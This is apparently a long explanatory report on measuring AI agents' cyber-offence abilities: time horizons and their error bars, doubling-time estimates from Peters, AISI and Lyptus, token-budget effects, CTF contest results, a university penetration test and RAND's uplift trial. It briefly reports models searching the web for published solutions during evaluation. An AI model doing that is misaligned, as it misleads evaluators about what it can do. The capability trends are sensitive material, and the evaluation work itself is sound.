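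**Errors in the human times.** METR estimates in its note that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Some of the longest recorded times are therefore likely to be too high, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

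### How evaluators calculate the error bars

A different set of tasks would have given a different horizon. Evaluators use the bootstrap to estimate how different. They draw task families at random from the suite, allowing the same family to come up more than once. They then draw tasks within those families and runs within those tasks in the same way, and fit the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeat this 10,000 times for their trend, and AISI repeats it 1,000 times for its cyber horizons. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

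Drawing whole tasks matters because an agent tends to solve a given task every time or never, so repeated runs on one task add less information than runs on different tasks. If runs depended only on the fitted chance of success, about 60% of the sets of runs in METR's data would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. The 70 runs in the invented table therefore give much less information than 70 runs on 70 different tasks would.

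The bootstrap intervals around time horizons are wide. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on software tasks at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. After METR (2026) enlarged the suite, increasing the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval fell from over four times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks, and the bootstrap doesn't account for errors in the human times.

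### Fitting the doubling time

Each model now has a horizon *h* and a release date. The evaluator plots log₂ *h* against the date and fits a straight line:

log₂ *h* = *c* + *m* / *D*

Here *m* is the number of months since some starting date, *c* is the height of the line on that date and *D* is the doubling time in months. If the line rises from 3 (8 minutes) to 6 (64 minutes) in 18 months, the horizon has doubled three times and *D* is 6 months.

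A horizon that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*D*) per year. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months for cyber tasks, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. Its estimate in February 2026 was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Over two years, the first rate would multiply the horizon by 8 and the second by about 34.

The trend is usually more certain than any single horizon. If a suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long, but the trend line keeps roughly the same slope. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, all the horizons would also be twice as long, and the doubling time would not change. Errors that affect short and long tasks differently do change the doubling time, as with the SWE-bench Verified estimates described earlier.

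The doubling time also depends on which models the evaluator includes. Most studies use only models that were the best available at release, since adding weaker models released later would flatten the trend line. Applying this rule still takes judgement. Peters included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as state of the art but left out the smaller o4-mini, even though its measured horizon was slightly longer than either of theirs at the time. He suspected this was due to chance, because each model had attempted each task only once and the suite had few long tasks.

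The choice of starting date can change the estimated doubling time more than leaving out a single model does. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019, but 5.7 months since 2024. AISI found that leaving out any one model moved its 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI describes the fitted curve as an imperfect summary of past results rather than a prediction.

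### When a model solves everything

The method doesn't work when a model solves every task on every run, because without any failures there is no way to estimate where the curve would cross 50%.

Suppose an agent succeeds in all ten runs at the 512-minute task, the longest in the invented suite, and *b* is fixed at 0.7. If its 50% horizon were 512 minutes, the chance of ten successes would be about 0.1%. The chance would be 55% with a horizon 16 times as long and 96% with one 256 times as long. A longer horizon always fits better, so the best-fitting horizon is infinite. For a model that fails every task, the best-fitting horizon shrinks to zero. *Think Fast* therefore leaves out benchmarks on which a model gets everything right or does no better than guessing.

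The estimate becomes unreliable even before a model reaches a perfect score. If the model fails only a few runs, many of the bootstrap's resampled suites will contain almost no failures, and the upper end of the interval becomes enormous. If those few failures are on short tasks, a slope fitted to that model alone may even be negative. This would mean that the agent does better as tasks get longer, and the formula would have no sensible interpretation.

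AISI's cyber suite is close to this point. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI considers horizons impossible to calculate without the limit because success rates are so high. The limit makes agents fail often enough to measure the curve, so the resulting horizon applies to an agent with a small token budget. For software, METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours.

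For such models, evaluators can still report that the horizon is probably above some value. To estimate how far above, they need harder tasks that the models sometimes fail.

### What a result claims

AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's test setup and with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks are similar to those in its narrow suite. Changing the token budget, the required success rate or the type of task can change the 16-minute figure, so the figure is incomplete without them.

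A time horizon measures human labour, though it is commonly misread as how long an AI system can work unattended. A system can also fail at tasks shorter than its horizon, although readers often assume it can do them all. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on software tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the mixed third.

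The horizon also doesn't show which tasks are safe to hand over without checking. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more. The formula gives the agent in the invented table a 99% horizon of about 40 seconds, but the shortest task the agent attempted took people 8 minutes, so no result supports that figure. METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

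## What have the studies of cyber time horizons found?

The studies by Peters, AISI and Lyptus Research all found that the cyber time horizon of the best models doubles in less than a year. They differ more on the length of the horizon. For models from mid-2025, Peters reported 6 minutes and AISI reported over an hour.

### Peters's estimate for 2019 to 2025

Peters tested nine models on 552 tasks, from terminal commands that take a person half a second to Cybench's 25-hour challenge. Each model made one attempt per task. On the CTFs, it could make up to 15 tool calls (such as running a command) for beginner tasks and up to 25 for harder ones. GPT-2 and GPT-3 can only continue a piece of text, so Peters showed them worked examples for the terminal tasks and assigned them a score of zero on every CTF.

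He found a 50% horizon of about 6 minutes for the best models and a doubling time of about 5 months. An exponential curve fits the seven models in the trend closely, with an R² of 0.94. But the early part of the trend lies below the range of task lengths he tested. The version of GPT-2 he used came out in November 2019, 67 months before the newest model in the study. At one doubling every 5 months, GPT-2's horizon would have been about 0.03 seconds, while the shortest task takes half a second.

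Peters also projected that the 6-minute horizon could reach a full week in a little over five years. Going from 6 minutes to 168 hours takes 10.7 doublings, or about four and a half years at 5 months each. A doubling time of 6 months fits his projection better. With this many doublings, an error of one month in the doubling time moves the date by almost a year.

He called the study a rough research note and listed its weaknesses. The models had almost certainly seen many of the tasks in training, which could have lengthened their horizons. He also caught models searching the web for published solutions several times before he restricted their network access. The limit on tool calls probably shortened the horizons, and he would have liked to allow larger budgets and several runs per task.

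### AISI's revised estimates

AISI keeps its tasks private, so contamination should matter less. Its Trends Report put the best models' 50% horizon at over an hour by mid-2025. That is more than ten times Peters's figure, probably because the tasks and human times differed. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 50% and 80% horizons were both doubling every 8 months.

By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for the 80% horizon was 4.7 months, measured since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

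AISI describes the change from 8 months to 4.7 months as an acceleration. Part of the change could be due to the choice of starting date, if the November estimate also included earlier years when progress was slower.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, were well above both trends. AISI couldn't tell in May whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. It also couldn't measure their horizons precisely, because the models so rarely failed.

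Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked for the same jump in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* by combining scores from about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. This supports AISI's finding that both models beat the trend, though these benchmarks mostly test how well models write exploits.

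In July 2026, AISI estimated the 80% horizon of the best models at roughly 2 hours, still with 2.5 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes, so the horizon had doubled almost three times in about nine months. At one doubling every 4.7 months, it would have reached only about an hour. The comparison is approximate because AISI fitted the curve differently in July.

### Lyptus Research's larger study

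Lyptus's study, published in spring 2026, covered Peters's five benchmarks and two more, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use real vulnerabilities in real software. Peters had wanted to add these because all the longer tasks in his first study were CTFs.

Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the main results in issue 452 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours. Both were above the trend since 2019, in which horizons double every 9.8 months, and the steeper trend since 2024, in which they double every 5.7 months. Only three of the 15 models Clark lists (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) came out before 2024, so the trend since 2019 depends heavily on them.

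Lyptus also estimated that GLM-5, an open-weight model, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. That lag equals the doubling time since 2024, so GLM-5's horizon was about half what the trend predicts for a closed model released the same day. AISI later estimated a similar lag of 4 to 7 months for open-weight models.

The horizons of about 3 hours were measured with a budget of 2 million tokens per task. With 10 million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. At the recent doubling time, an increase of that size would take about ten months without a larger budget. Lyptus's researchers concluded that they were probably still underestimating how fast models improve.

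The larger token budget may not explain all of the improvement. Agentlab's unsigned summary describes the 10.5 hours as the result of re-running the tasks the model had failed. If so, those tasks got a second attempt as well as more tokens. If an agent solves a certain kind of task half the time, re-running only its failures would raise its success rate to 75% even if the extra tokens made no difference. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could also re-run the failures with the original 2 million tokens.

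### The results side by side

| Study | Tasks | Source of human times | Budget per attempt | Reliability | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 552 from five datasets | First solve times and estimates, many AI-assisted | 15 or 25 tool calls on CTFs | 50% | 6 minutes | About 5 months since 2019 |
| AISI, November 2025 | Narrow cyber suite | Timed experts and expert estimates | – | 50% | Over an hour | 8 months |
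| AISI, February 2026 | Narrow cyber suite | Timed experts and expert estimates | 2.5 million tokens | 80% | 16 minutes (Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus, spring 2026 | 291, covering seven benchmarks | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 2 million tokens | 50% | 3.2 hours (Opus 4.6) | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow cyber suite | Timed experts and expert estimates | 2.5 million tokens | 80% | About 2 hours | 67 to 91 days over the past year |
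| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow cyber suite | Timed experts and expert estimates | 50 million tokens | 80% | About 14 hours | 40 to 50 days over the past year |

The July doubling times come from The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

Peters's doubling time of 5 months and Lyptus's of 5.7 months are similar but cover different periods. For the whole period since 2019, Lyptus's figure is 9.8 months, almost twice Peters's. GPT-2 probably explains much of the difference. According to The Decoder, Lyptus gave it a horizon of about 30 seconds, while Peters's trend implies 0.03 seconds. Growth from 30 seconds to 3.2 hours takes fewer than nine doublings, spread over more than six years.

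The estimates for recent models are closer together. Lyptus estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, and AISI estimates 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI used its own tasks, so this agreement is more informative than agreement between Lyptus and Peters, who shared benchmarks and a researcher. Even so, Lyptus's rate would give only about half as much growth over two years as AISI's.

### How a token cap changes the horizon

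Longer tasks usually take more tokens, so a fixed token cap tends to cut them off first. AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each task in a set of 78 AISI hacking tasks and 211 METR software tasks. This number rose with the time a person takes to do the task. In AISI's summary, a task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long one takes billions.

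These figures are very rough. AISI reports that the number of tokens a task needs follows a power law in its human solve time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. With an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would need 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not a thousand times as many. Mythos Preview also solved all six tasks of eight hours or more within 2.5 million tokens. A task's human solve time is therefore only a loose guide to the token budget it needs.

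No model that AISI tested succeeded at the 32-step network attack until it had at least 30 million tokens. AISI now estimates that the attack takes an expert about 20 hours, up from an earlier estimate of 14.

Raising the cap on the narrow suite from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's 80% horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, and the best models' from roughly 2 hours to 14. These horizons became six or seven times as long with 20 times the budget. In Lyptus's study, a fivefold increase in budget made the horizon 3.4 times as long. In all three results, the horizon grew on average by 50% to 70% each time the budget doubled.

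The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. In May, AISI considered it impossible to calculate horizons without the lower cap. In July, it used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values for the curve's parameters and so gives a finite horizon even when there are few failures. But the result depends partly on the strength of the penalty. As of May, the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours, so unless AISI has added longer ones, 14 hours is an extrapolation.

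The budget also changes how fast models seem to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Suppose a larger budget raises an old model's horizon from 10 to 20 minutes, and raises the horizon of a model released a year later from 40 minutes to 4 hours. Over that year, the horizon grows fourfold with the small budget (doubling every 6 months) and 12-fold with the large one (doubling every 3.3 months).

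At the rates The Decoder reports, the horizon would grow about 16- to 44-fold in a year with 2.5 million tokens, and about 160- to 560-fold with 50 million. One year of data on a few models is a weak basis for projecting either rate.

### The case for and against a cap

AISI accepts that its cap understates what models can do, because the cap keeps horizons measurable and results comparable over time. Testing with a low cap also costs less.

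Other researchers at AISI are more critical of low caps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare using a low cap to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They analysed results for ten models on 71 of AISI's CTFs, with five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run. When an agent's record grew too long for the model to read, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary so the agent could keep working. They recommend reporting performance over a wide range of budgets and comparing models at the same budgets.

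Under both positions, models should get equal budgets. But an equal budget still biases the trend if the cap holds back newer models more than older ones. The series at 2.5 million tokens therefore measures progress in what models can do on a small budget. That is still useful for judging what an attacker with little money could do, as McFadyen and colleagues also note. For a better-funded attacker, the results at 50 million tokens are more relevant, though less precise. Many attackers could afford that budget, at about $10 per run.

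Success rates also don't show a natural point at which to stop raising the token budget. In its joint study with Irregular, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is between 5 and 6 points per doubling, but each doubling can cost twice as much as the one before.

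Irregular proposes using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose ten runs at $1 each produce one success, ten runs at $4 produce eight, and ten runs at $10 produce nine. The cost per success is $10, $5 and about $11. The lowest figure marks the budget beyond which spending more on tokens raises the cost per success. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do would still have to spend more than that on each run.

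### Comparison with software tasks

AISI calculated a doubling time from METR's results on software tasks, using 80% horizons for models from o1-preview onwards. It got 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. These are close to AISI's 4.7 months for hacking, and 4.2 falls within the range AISI got by leaving out one model at a time. AISI notes that METR tested a slightly different set of models.

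Similar rates are plausible because the same models attempt both kinds of task. Peters thought larger models, better training and longer reasoning were probably driving both trends. But the match depends on AISI's low token cap, because the hacking trend is steeper with 50 million tokens. According to AISI, METR's results suggest that the gains from very large token budgets may not hold for all software tasks.

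The horizons themselves are further apart. Peters's 6-minute horizon for hacking was about a tenth of METR's figure for software at the time. For Opus 4.6, Lyptus measured 3.2 hours on hacking tasks and METR measured about 12 hours on software, a factor of less than four. The smaller gap doesn't show that hacking ability is catching up, because Lyptus replaced many of Peters's human times with estimates from professionals. AISI's own tests show a smaller difference. AISI reported that the best models in 2025 completed over 40% of its hour-long software tasks and had a 50% horizon of over an hour on hacking tasks.

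### GPT-6 Astra and later models

AISI's blog lists no new study of cyber horizons between July and late October 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* instead reports the model's success rates on FrontierCyber challenges, which were 63% on easy ones, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The difficulty labels don't include human solve times, so these rates can't be converted into a horizon.

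In December 2026, AISI published results from a new cyber range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Its makers did not plant a route through the network, so an agent has to find its own. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never completed it. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

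AISI regards these results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But a setup error made the test easier by giving the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, and the network had no human defenders.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in just over five hours of running time, which is not a time horizon. Even a reliable estimate of how long the range takes a human would only suggest that the two Astra models have horizons longer than that time and that GPT-5.6 Sol has a shorter one. AISI leaves cyber ranges out of its horizon estimates because it has so few ranges.

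## How do AI agents compare with people given the same tasks?

First solve times, expertise tiers and time horizons all start from a rating of each task's difficulty, which evaluators don't need if people and AI systems attempt the same tasks. Researchers have compared the two this way in live competitions, on a real university network and in a controlled trial. The results depend on who the people were and how similar their working conditions were to those of the AI systems.

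### AI entries in live competitions

Organisers of CTF competitions usually write new challenges, so a model can't have memorised the solutions, and people are already competing, which provides a comparison. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* argues that many earlier tests underestimated AI systems, and proposes open contests in which teams compete to get the best performance out of them. Preparation time can vary widely between teams. According to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, one team spent about 500 hours building its agent and another spent 17 hours improving prompts for existing agents.

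Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven contests between February and June 2025, five of them CTFs. Later that year, Palisade Research, which tests what AI systems can do, entered GPT-5 in three more. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) report the results in *GPT-5 at CTFs*.

| Model | Competition | Challenges solved | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | PicoCTF (for school students) | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
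| Claude | AI vs Human CTF | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| Claude | PlaidCTF | 0 | – |
| Claude | DEF CON CTF Qualifier | 0 | – |
| Claude | Airbnb (invited technology companies) | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |
| GPT-5 | ASIS CTF qualifier | – | 25th of 368 |
| GPT-5 | CorCTF | – | 49th of 474 |
| GPT-5 | snakeCTF qualifier | – | 43rd of 518 |

In April 2025, Claude couldn't solve any challenges in the two hardest contests it entered. A few months later, GPT-5 spent about a third of ASIS, one of the year's highest-rated contests, in the top three and finished between the world's third- and seventh-ranked teams. This fits with rapid progress, but the contests had different challenges and opponents, so the results can't show how much the models improved.

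GPT-5 also had some human help. Palisade's staff pasted challenges into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When ChatGPT's solution failed, they gave it the error message. In the AI vs Human contest, Claude could read challenge files and submit flags by itself, but the researcher responsible for it was moving house and started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd instead of 30th if it had started on time.

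Several teams had solved 19 of the 20 challenges, so their ranks depended on speed, and half an hour made a big difference. The agent CAI also solved 19 and came first among the AI teams, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025).

A rank also depends on when someone reads the leaderboard. At the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days. *CAI* reports that the CAI agent was 22nd when its developers stopped it three hours into another contest, and that it ended up 859th of 8,129. Agents don't always start fast, though. In an industrial systems contest described in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), CAI had 2,900 points after two hours, when the leaders had 7,300. It was in the lead by the eighth hour, although it had needed human intervention on some of the early challenges.

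The tasks can differ too. Claude's other two contests involved defending a network from human attackers. In one, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they did the human teams. In the other, only the human teams had to protect physical devices such as security cameras.

### What a percentile means

A percentile is the share of the field that a contestant beat, so it depends on who is counted. GPT-5's 25th place at ASIS put it ahead of about 93% of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge, or about 97% of the 715 that registered. Claude placed in the top 3% of all teams in PicoCTF, but in the top 5% of the 6,533 that solved at least one challenge.

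Teams that solve one challenge may still have barely played. GPT-5 solved ten challenges across its three contests, about three each, and beat roughly 90% of teams or more. In PlaidCTF, about 70% of teams solved nothing, so one solve would have moved Claude from joint last into the top third. The few challenges behind a high percentile can still be hard. For example, GPT-5 solved the ASIS cryptography challenge "Empties", which fewer than one in ten teams solved.

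Reworr and colleagues write that GPT-5 outperformed 93% of "human experts", by which they mean the 368 teams at ASIS. A team only had to solve one challenge to be counted, which doesn't make its members experts. The strength of the competing teams matters as much as the percentile. Claude beat about 78% of the invited company teams at the Airbnb contest, which may be a better result than beating 97% of the teams in a contest for school students.

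AI teams can also work on every challenge at once. Suppose a contest has 20 challenges and an agent needs 30 minutes for each. One copy would take ten hours, while 20 copies would finish in half an hour at about the same total cost. A team of five people would have to recruit 15 more to do the same. Anthropic ran several copies of Claude at once in the AI vs Human contest, which partly explains why Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for the first 17 minutes. Attackers would have this advantage too, but Claude's pace in the contest doesn't show that it is faster than a person on any one challenge.

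Human times for single challenges, like first solve times, include any hours before a team opened the challenge. GPT-5 Pro solved Empties in 35 minutes, while the median human solve took 5 hours and 52 minutes and the fastest took 25 minutes. GPT-5 Pro was therefore close to the fastest team, but it was probably less than ten times as fast as the median team was once that team started working.

"Human" teams may also use AI, in which case an AI system's percentile among them is not its percentile among unaided people. Reworr and colleagues observed at least one in four participants using AI at another event. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that in a 2026 contest for company security teams, 17 of the top 25 teams had an account for an AI agent, compared with 16 of the 75 teams ranked 26th to 100th. These figures cover only accounts labelled as agents, so they would miss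 a player who consulted a chatbot.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* studied a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. The best of 12 autonomous agent setups, allowed up to three attempts at each challenge, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95. Many of its opponents could use the same Claude models through a chat assistant the researchers offered, so the result partly compares two ways of using those models. The same agent with a weaker model scored 1,100 points. With occasional guidance from its developers, the best setup later solved two of the five challenges it had failed, which would have put it in first place.

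Organisers can still keep AI out of a contest. The Swiss university EPFL held the 2026 LakeCTF final in person, with ten teams, and banned large language models (EPFL, 2026). Percentiles from such a contest would be easier to interpret, but ten teams are too few to give a precise percentile.

Companies also use percentiles to advertise. Tenzai claimed that its hacking agent outranked more than 99% of human participants across a set of CTFs, according to SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026). To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know how many teams seriously took part, how many challenges the agent solved and whether its opponents used AI.

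### NeuroGrid

The largest of these comparisons took place in November 2025 on Hack The Box, a platform for security training and competitions. Human-only teams and teams with AI agents had 72 hours to solve the same 36 challenges, which covered nine security domains and four difficulty levels. People supervised the AI agents and could intervene, so the event tested AI-assisted teams rather than AI working alone.

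Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* analyses the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. Of these, 441 human teams (46%) and 87 AI teams (about 73%) completed at least one. Another 379 human teams and 36 AI teams registered but did not attempt any challenges.

Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams. Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each of the 36 challenges, then averaged the ratios. This method gives a lot of weight to challenges that few human teams solved. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve one challenge, while 5% and 1% solve another. The ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5. But the average solve rates are 22.5% for AI teams and 10.5% for human teams, a ratio of only 2.1.

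Hack The Box also gives average solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7. On the cover of its report, it says the comparison covers teams that completed at least one challenge, but in a press release it describes the 16% as the rate of "top human-only teams". The first description seems more likely, since 16% is only about six challenges.

The size of the AI teams' lead depended on the difficulty of the challenge:

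| Difficulty | AI teams' solve rate | Human teams' solve rate | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 42.6% | 19.1% | 2.40 |
| Easy | 20.1% | 5.9% | – |
| Medium | – | – | 3.89 |
| Hard | – | – | 2.97 |

Three of the challenges had no solves by AI teams, so their ratios are zero. If those were hard challenges, they would explain part of the drop at the hard level. The average ratio by domain ranged from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding. Hack The Box attributes the smaller leads in domains such as reverse engineering to human creativity, but the solve rates don't test that explanation.

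The results on speed are mixed. For each challenge, Hack The Box compared the median solve times of the teams that solved it. By this measure, AI teams were 1.4 times as fast overall and about 4 times as fast among the top 5%. However, Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were marginally slower on average across all solvers, and TechIntelPro reports that lower-ranked AI teams were sometimes 12.5% slower because their agents got stuck in unproductive loops. These findings could all be correct, because a few very slow teams raise an average but hardly affect a median. The comparison also leaves out teams that failed. If AI helped weaker teams solve challenges they would otherwise have failed, their slow times would make the AI group look slower, while similar human teams would fail and not be counted.

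The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. But there were eight times as many human teams, which favours humans when comparing the best teams, just as a larger field shortens first solve times. The elite speed figure may also be based on very few AI teams. If Hack The Box ranked the two groups separately, the top 5% contained about 48 human teams and six AI teams.

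Nobody assigned teams to the two groups at random, so people who enter a contest with an AI agent may be more skilled or more committed than the average human-only team. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the findings. Its report, addressed to heads of security, recommends training staff to work with AI, a service the company sells. The number of challenges each team solved is fairly solid evidence, but the report's advice on hiring goes well beyond it.

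### A penetration test on a real network

In a penetration test, an organisation hires people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses they find. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which ten professionals and several AI agents tested the same university network of about 8,000 machines. Several of the professionals had previously discovered serious flaws in software with hundreds of thousands of users. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked them to work for at least ten hours. The agents included ARTEMIS, a new scaffold in which a supervising model sends out sub-agents that can work in parallel. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

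There was no fixed list of flags, so Lin and colleagues needed a way to score the findings. Each valid finding earned points for how hard the flaw was to detect (*D*) and exploit (*E*), and for how serious it was (*W*):

- Score for a flaw that the tester exploited: *D* + *E* + *W*
- Score for a flaw that the tester only confirmed: *D* − 0.2 × *E* + *W*

*D* and *E* each range from 1 to 10, and *W* ranges from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. For example, a critical flaw with *D* = 3 and *E* = 3 earns 14 points if the tester exploits it and 10.4 if not. The final score is the sum of the points for all valid findings.

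| Rank (of 15) | Tester | Submissions | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
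| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

CyAgent is the agent from Cybench. GPT-5 came 7th, 11th or last depending on the scaffold, so the study can't support one overall claim about how GPT-5 compares with professionals. Three other scaffolds found nothing, two of them because the model refused the task.

ARTEMIS would still place second if submissions were scored on seriousness alone, and would drop only to third if they were scored on difficulty alone. But the formula doesn't penalize false reports, which would waste a real client's time. ARTEMIS made two invalid submissions and beat the next professional by 5.2 points, so a penalty of more than 2.6 points for each would have dropped it to third.

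Lin and colleagues point out that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the professional.

ARTEMIS and the professionals also succeeded on different flaws, which a ranking doesn't show. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required working with a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS missed it. No professional exploited an old server whose login page modern browsers refused to load, but ARTEMIS, which works through text commands, got in. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, which suggests that it struggled more to notice these flaws than to exploit them.

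Ten professionals are too few to reliably estimate how the profession would do. The top scorer had also studied the network before the official start. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues say they designed a second version of the scaffold after analysing how a strong participant had worked. If that version is the one that came second, it had some indirect help from a human competitor. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so neither the professionals nor the AI agents had to avoid detection.

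### RAND's trial and the later agents

Competitions and penetration tests can't show how much AI helps a given person, because the people who use it differ from those who don't. A randomised trial avoids this problem. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one that AISI commissioned from RAND, a research institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 novices and technically trained people attempted three simulated multi-step attacks. Half of the participants could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

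On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Half of the people with AI access had a model refuse at least one request.

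Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that AI made no difference. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 39 people. The standard error of a difference between two such groups can be as large as 11 percentage points, so an observed gain of 18 points could reflect a true effect anywhere from a slight loss to a gain of about 40 points.

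RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the trial had eight hours. RAND's staff used simple prompts with no real security knowledge and intervened only when a process hung. In at least one case, a model built on what a different model had already done to the target, so that run didn't start from the same point as the human attempts.

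RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible, but RAND didn't repeat the trial with novices using the agent. The models were also both newer and able to act directly instead of advising a person, so the effects of these two changes are hard to tell apart. The university contest suggests that acting directly matters, because agents there beat most teams that could consult the same models by chat. RAND could separate the two effects by running the 2025 models as agents on its challenges.

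### Direct comparisons and difficulty scales

Comparing agents and people directly doesn't depend on estimates of how long a task takes or what skill it demands. It can also cover abilities that are hard to rate task by task. In the ARTEMIS study, testers had to choose their own targets among thousands of machines and decide what was worth reporting. Almost half of one agent's reports were invalid, which a success rate on practitioner-tier CTFs would not have shown.

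But a rank is hard to reuse. Evaluators can't compare GPT-5's 25th place with a newer model's result unless that model faces the same challenges, and the human teams won't play them again. The ARTEMIS study is hard to repeat because the university fixed the flaws that testers reported. By contrast, once evaluators have rated a set of private tasks by human solve time or skill tier, they can test every new model on it, as AISI has done.

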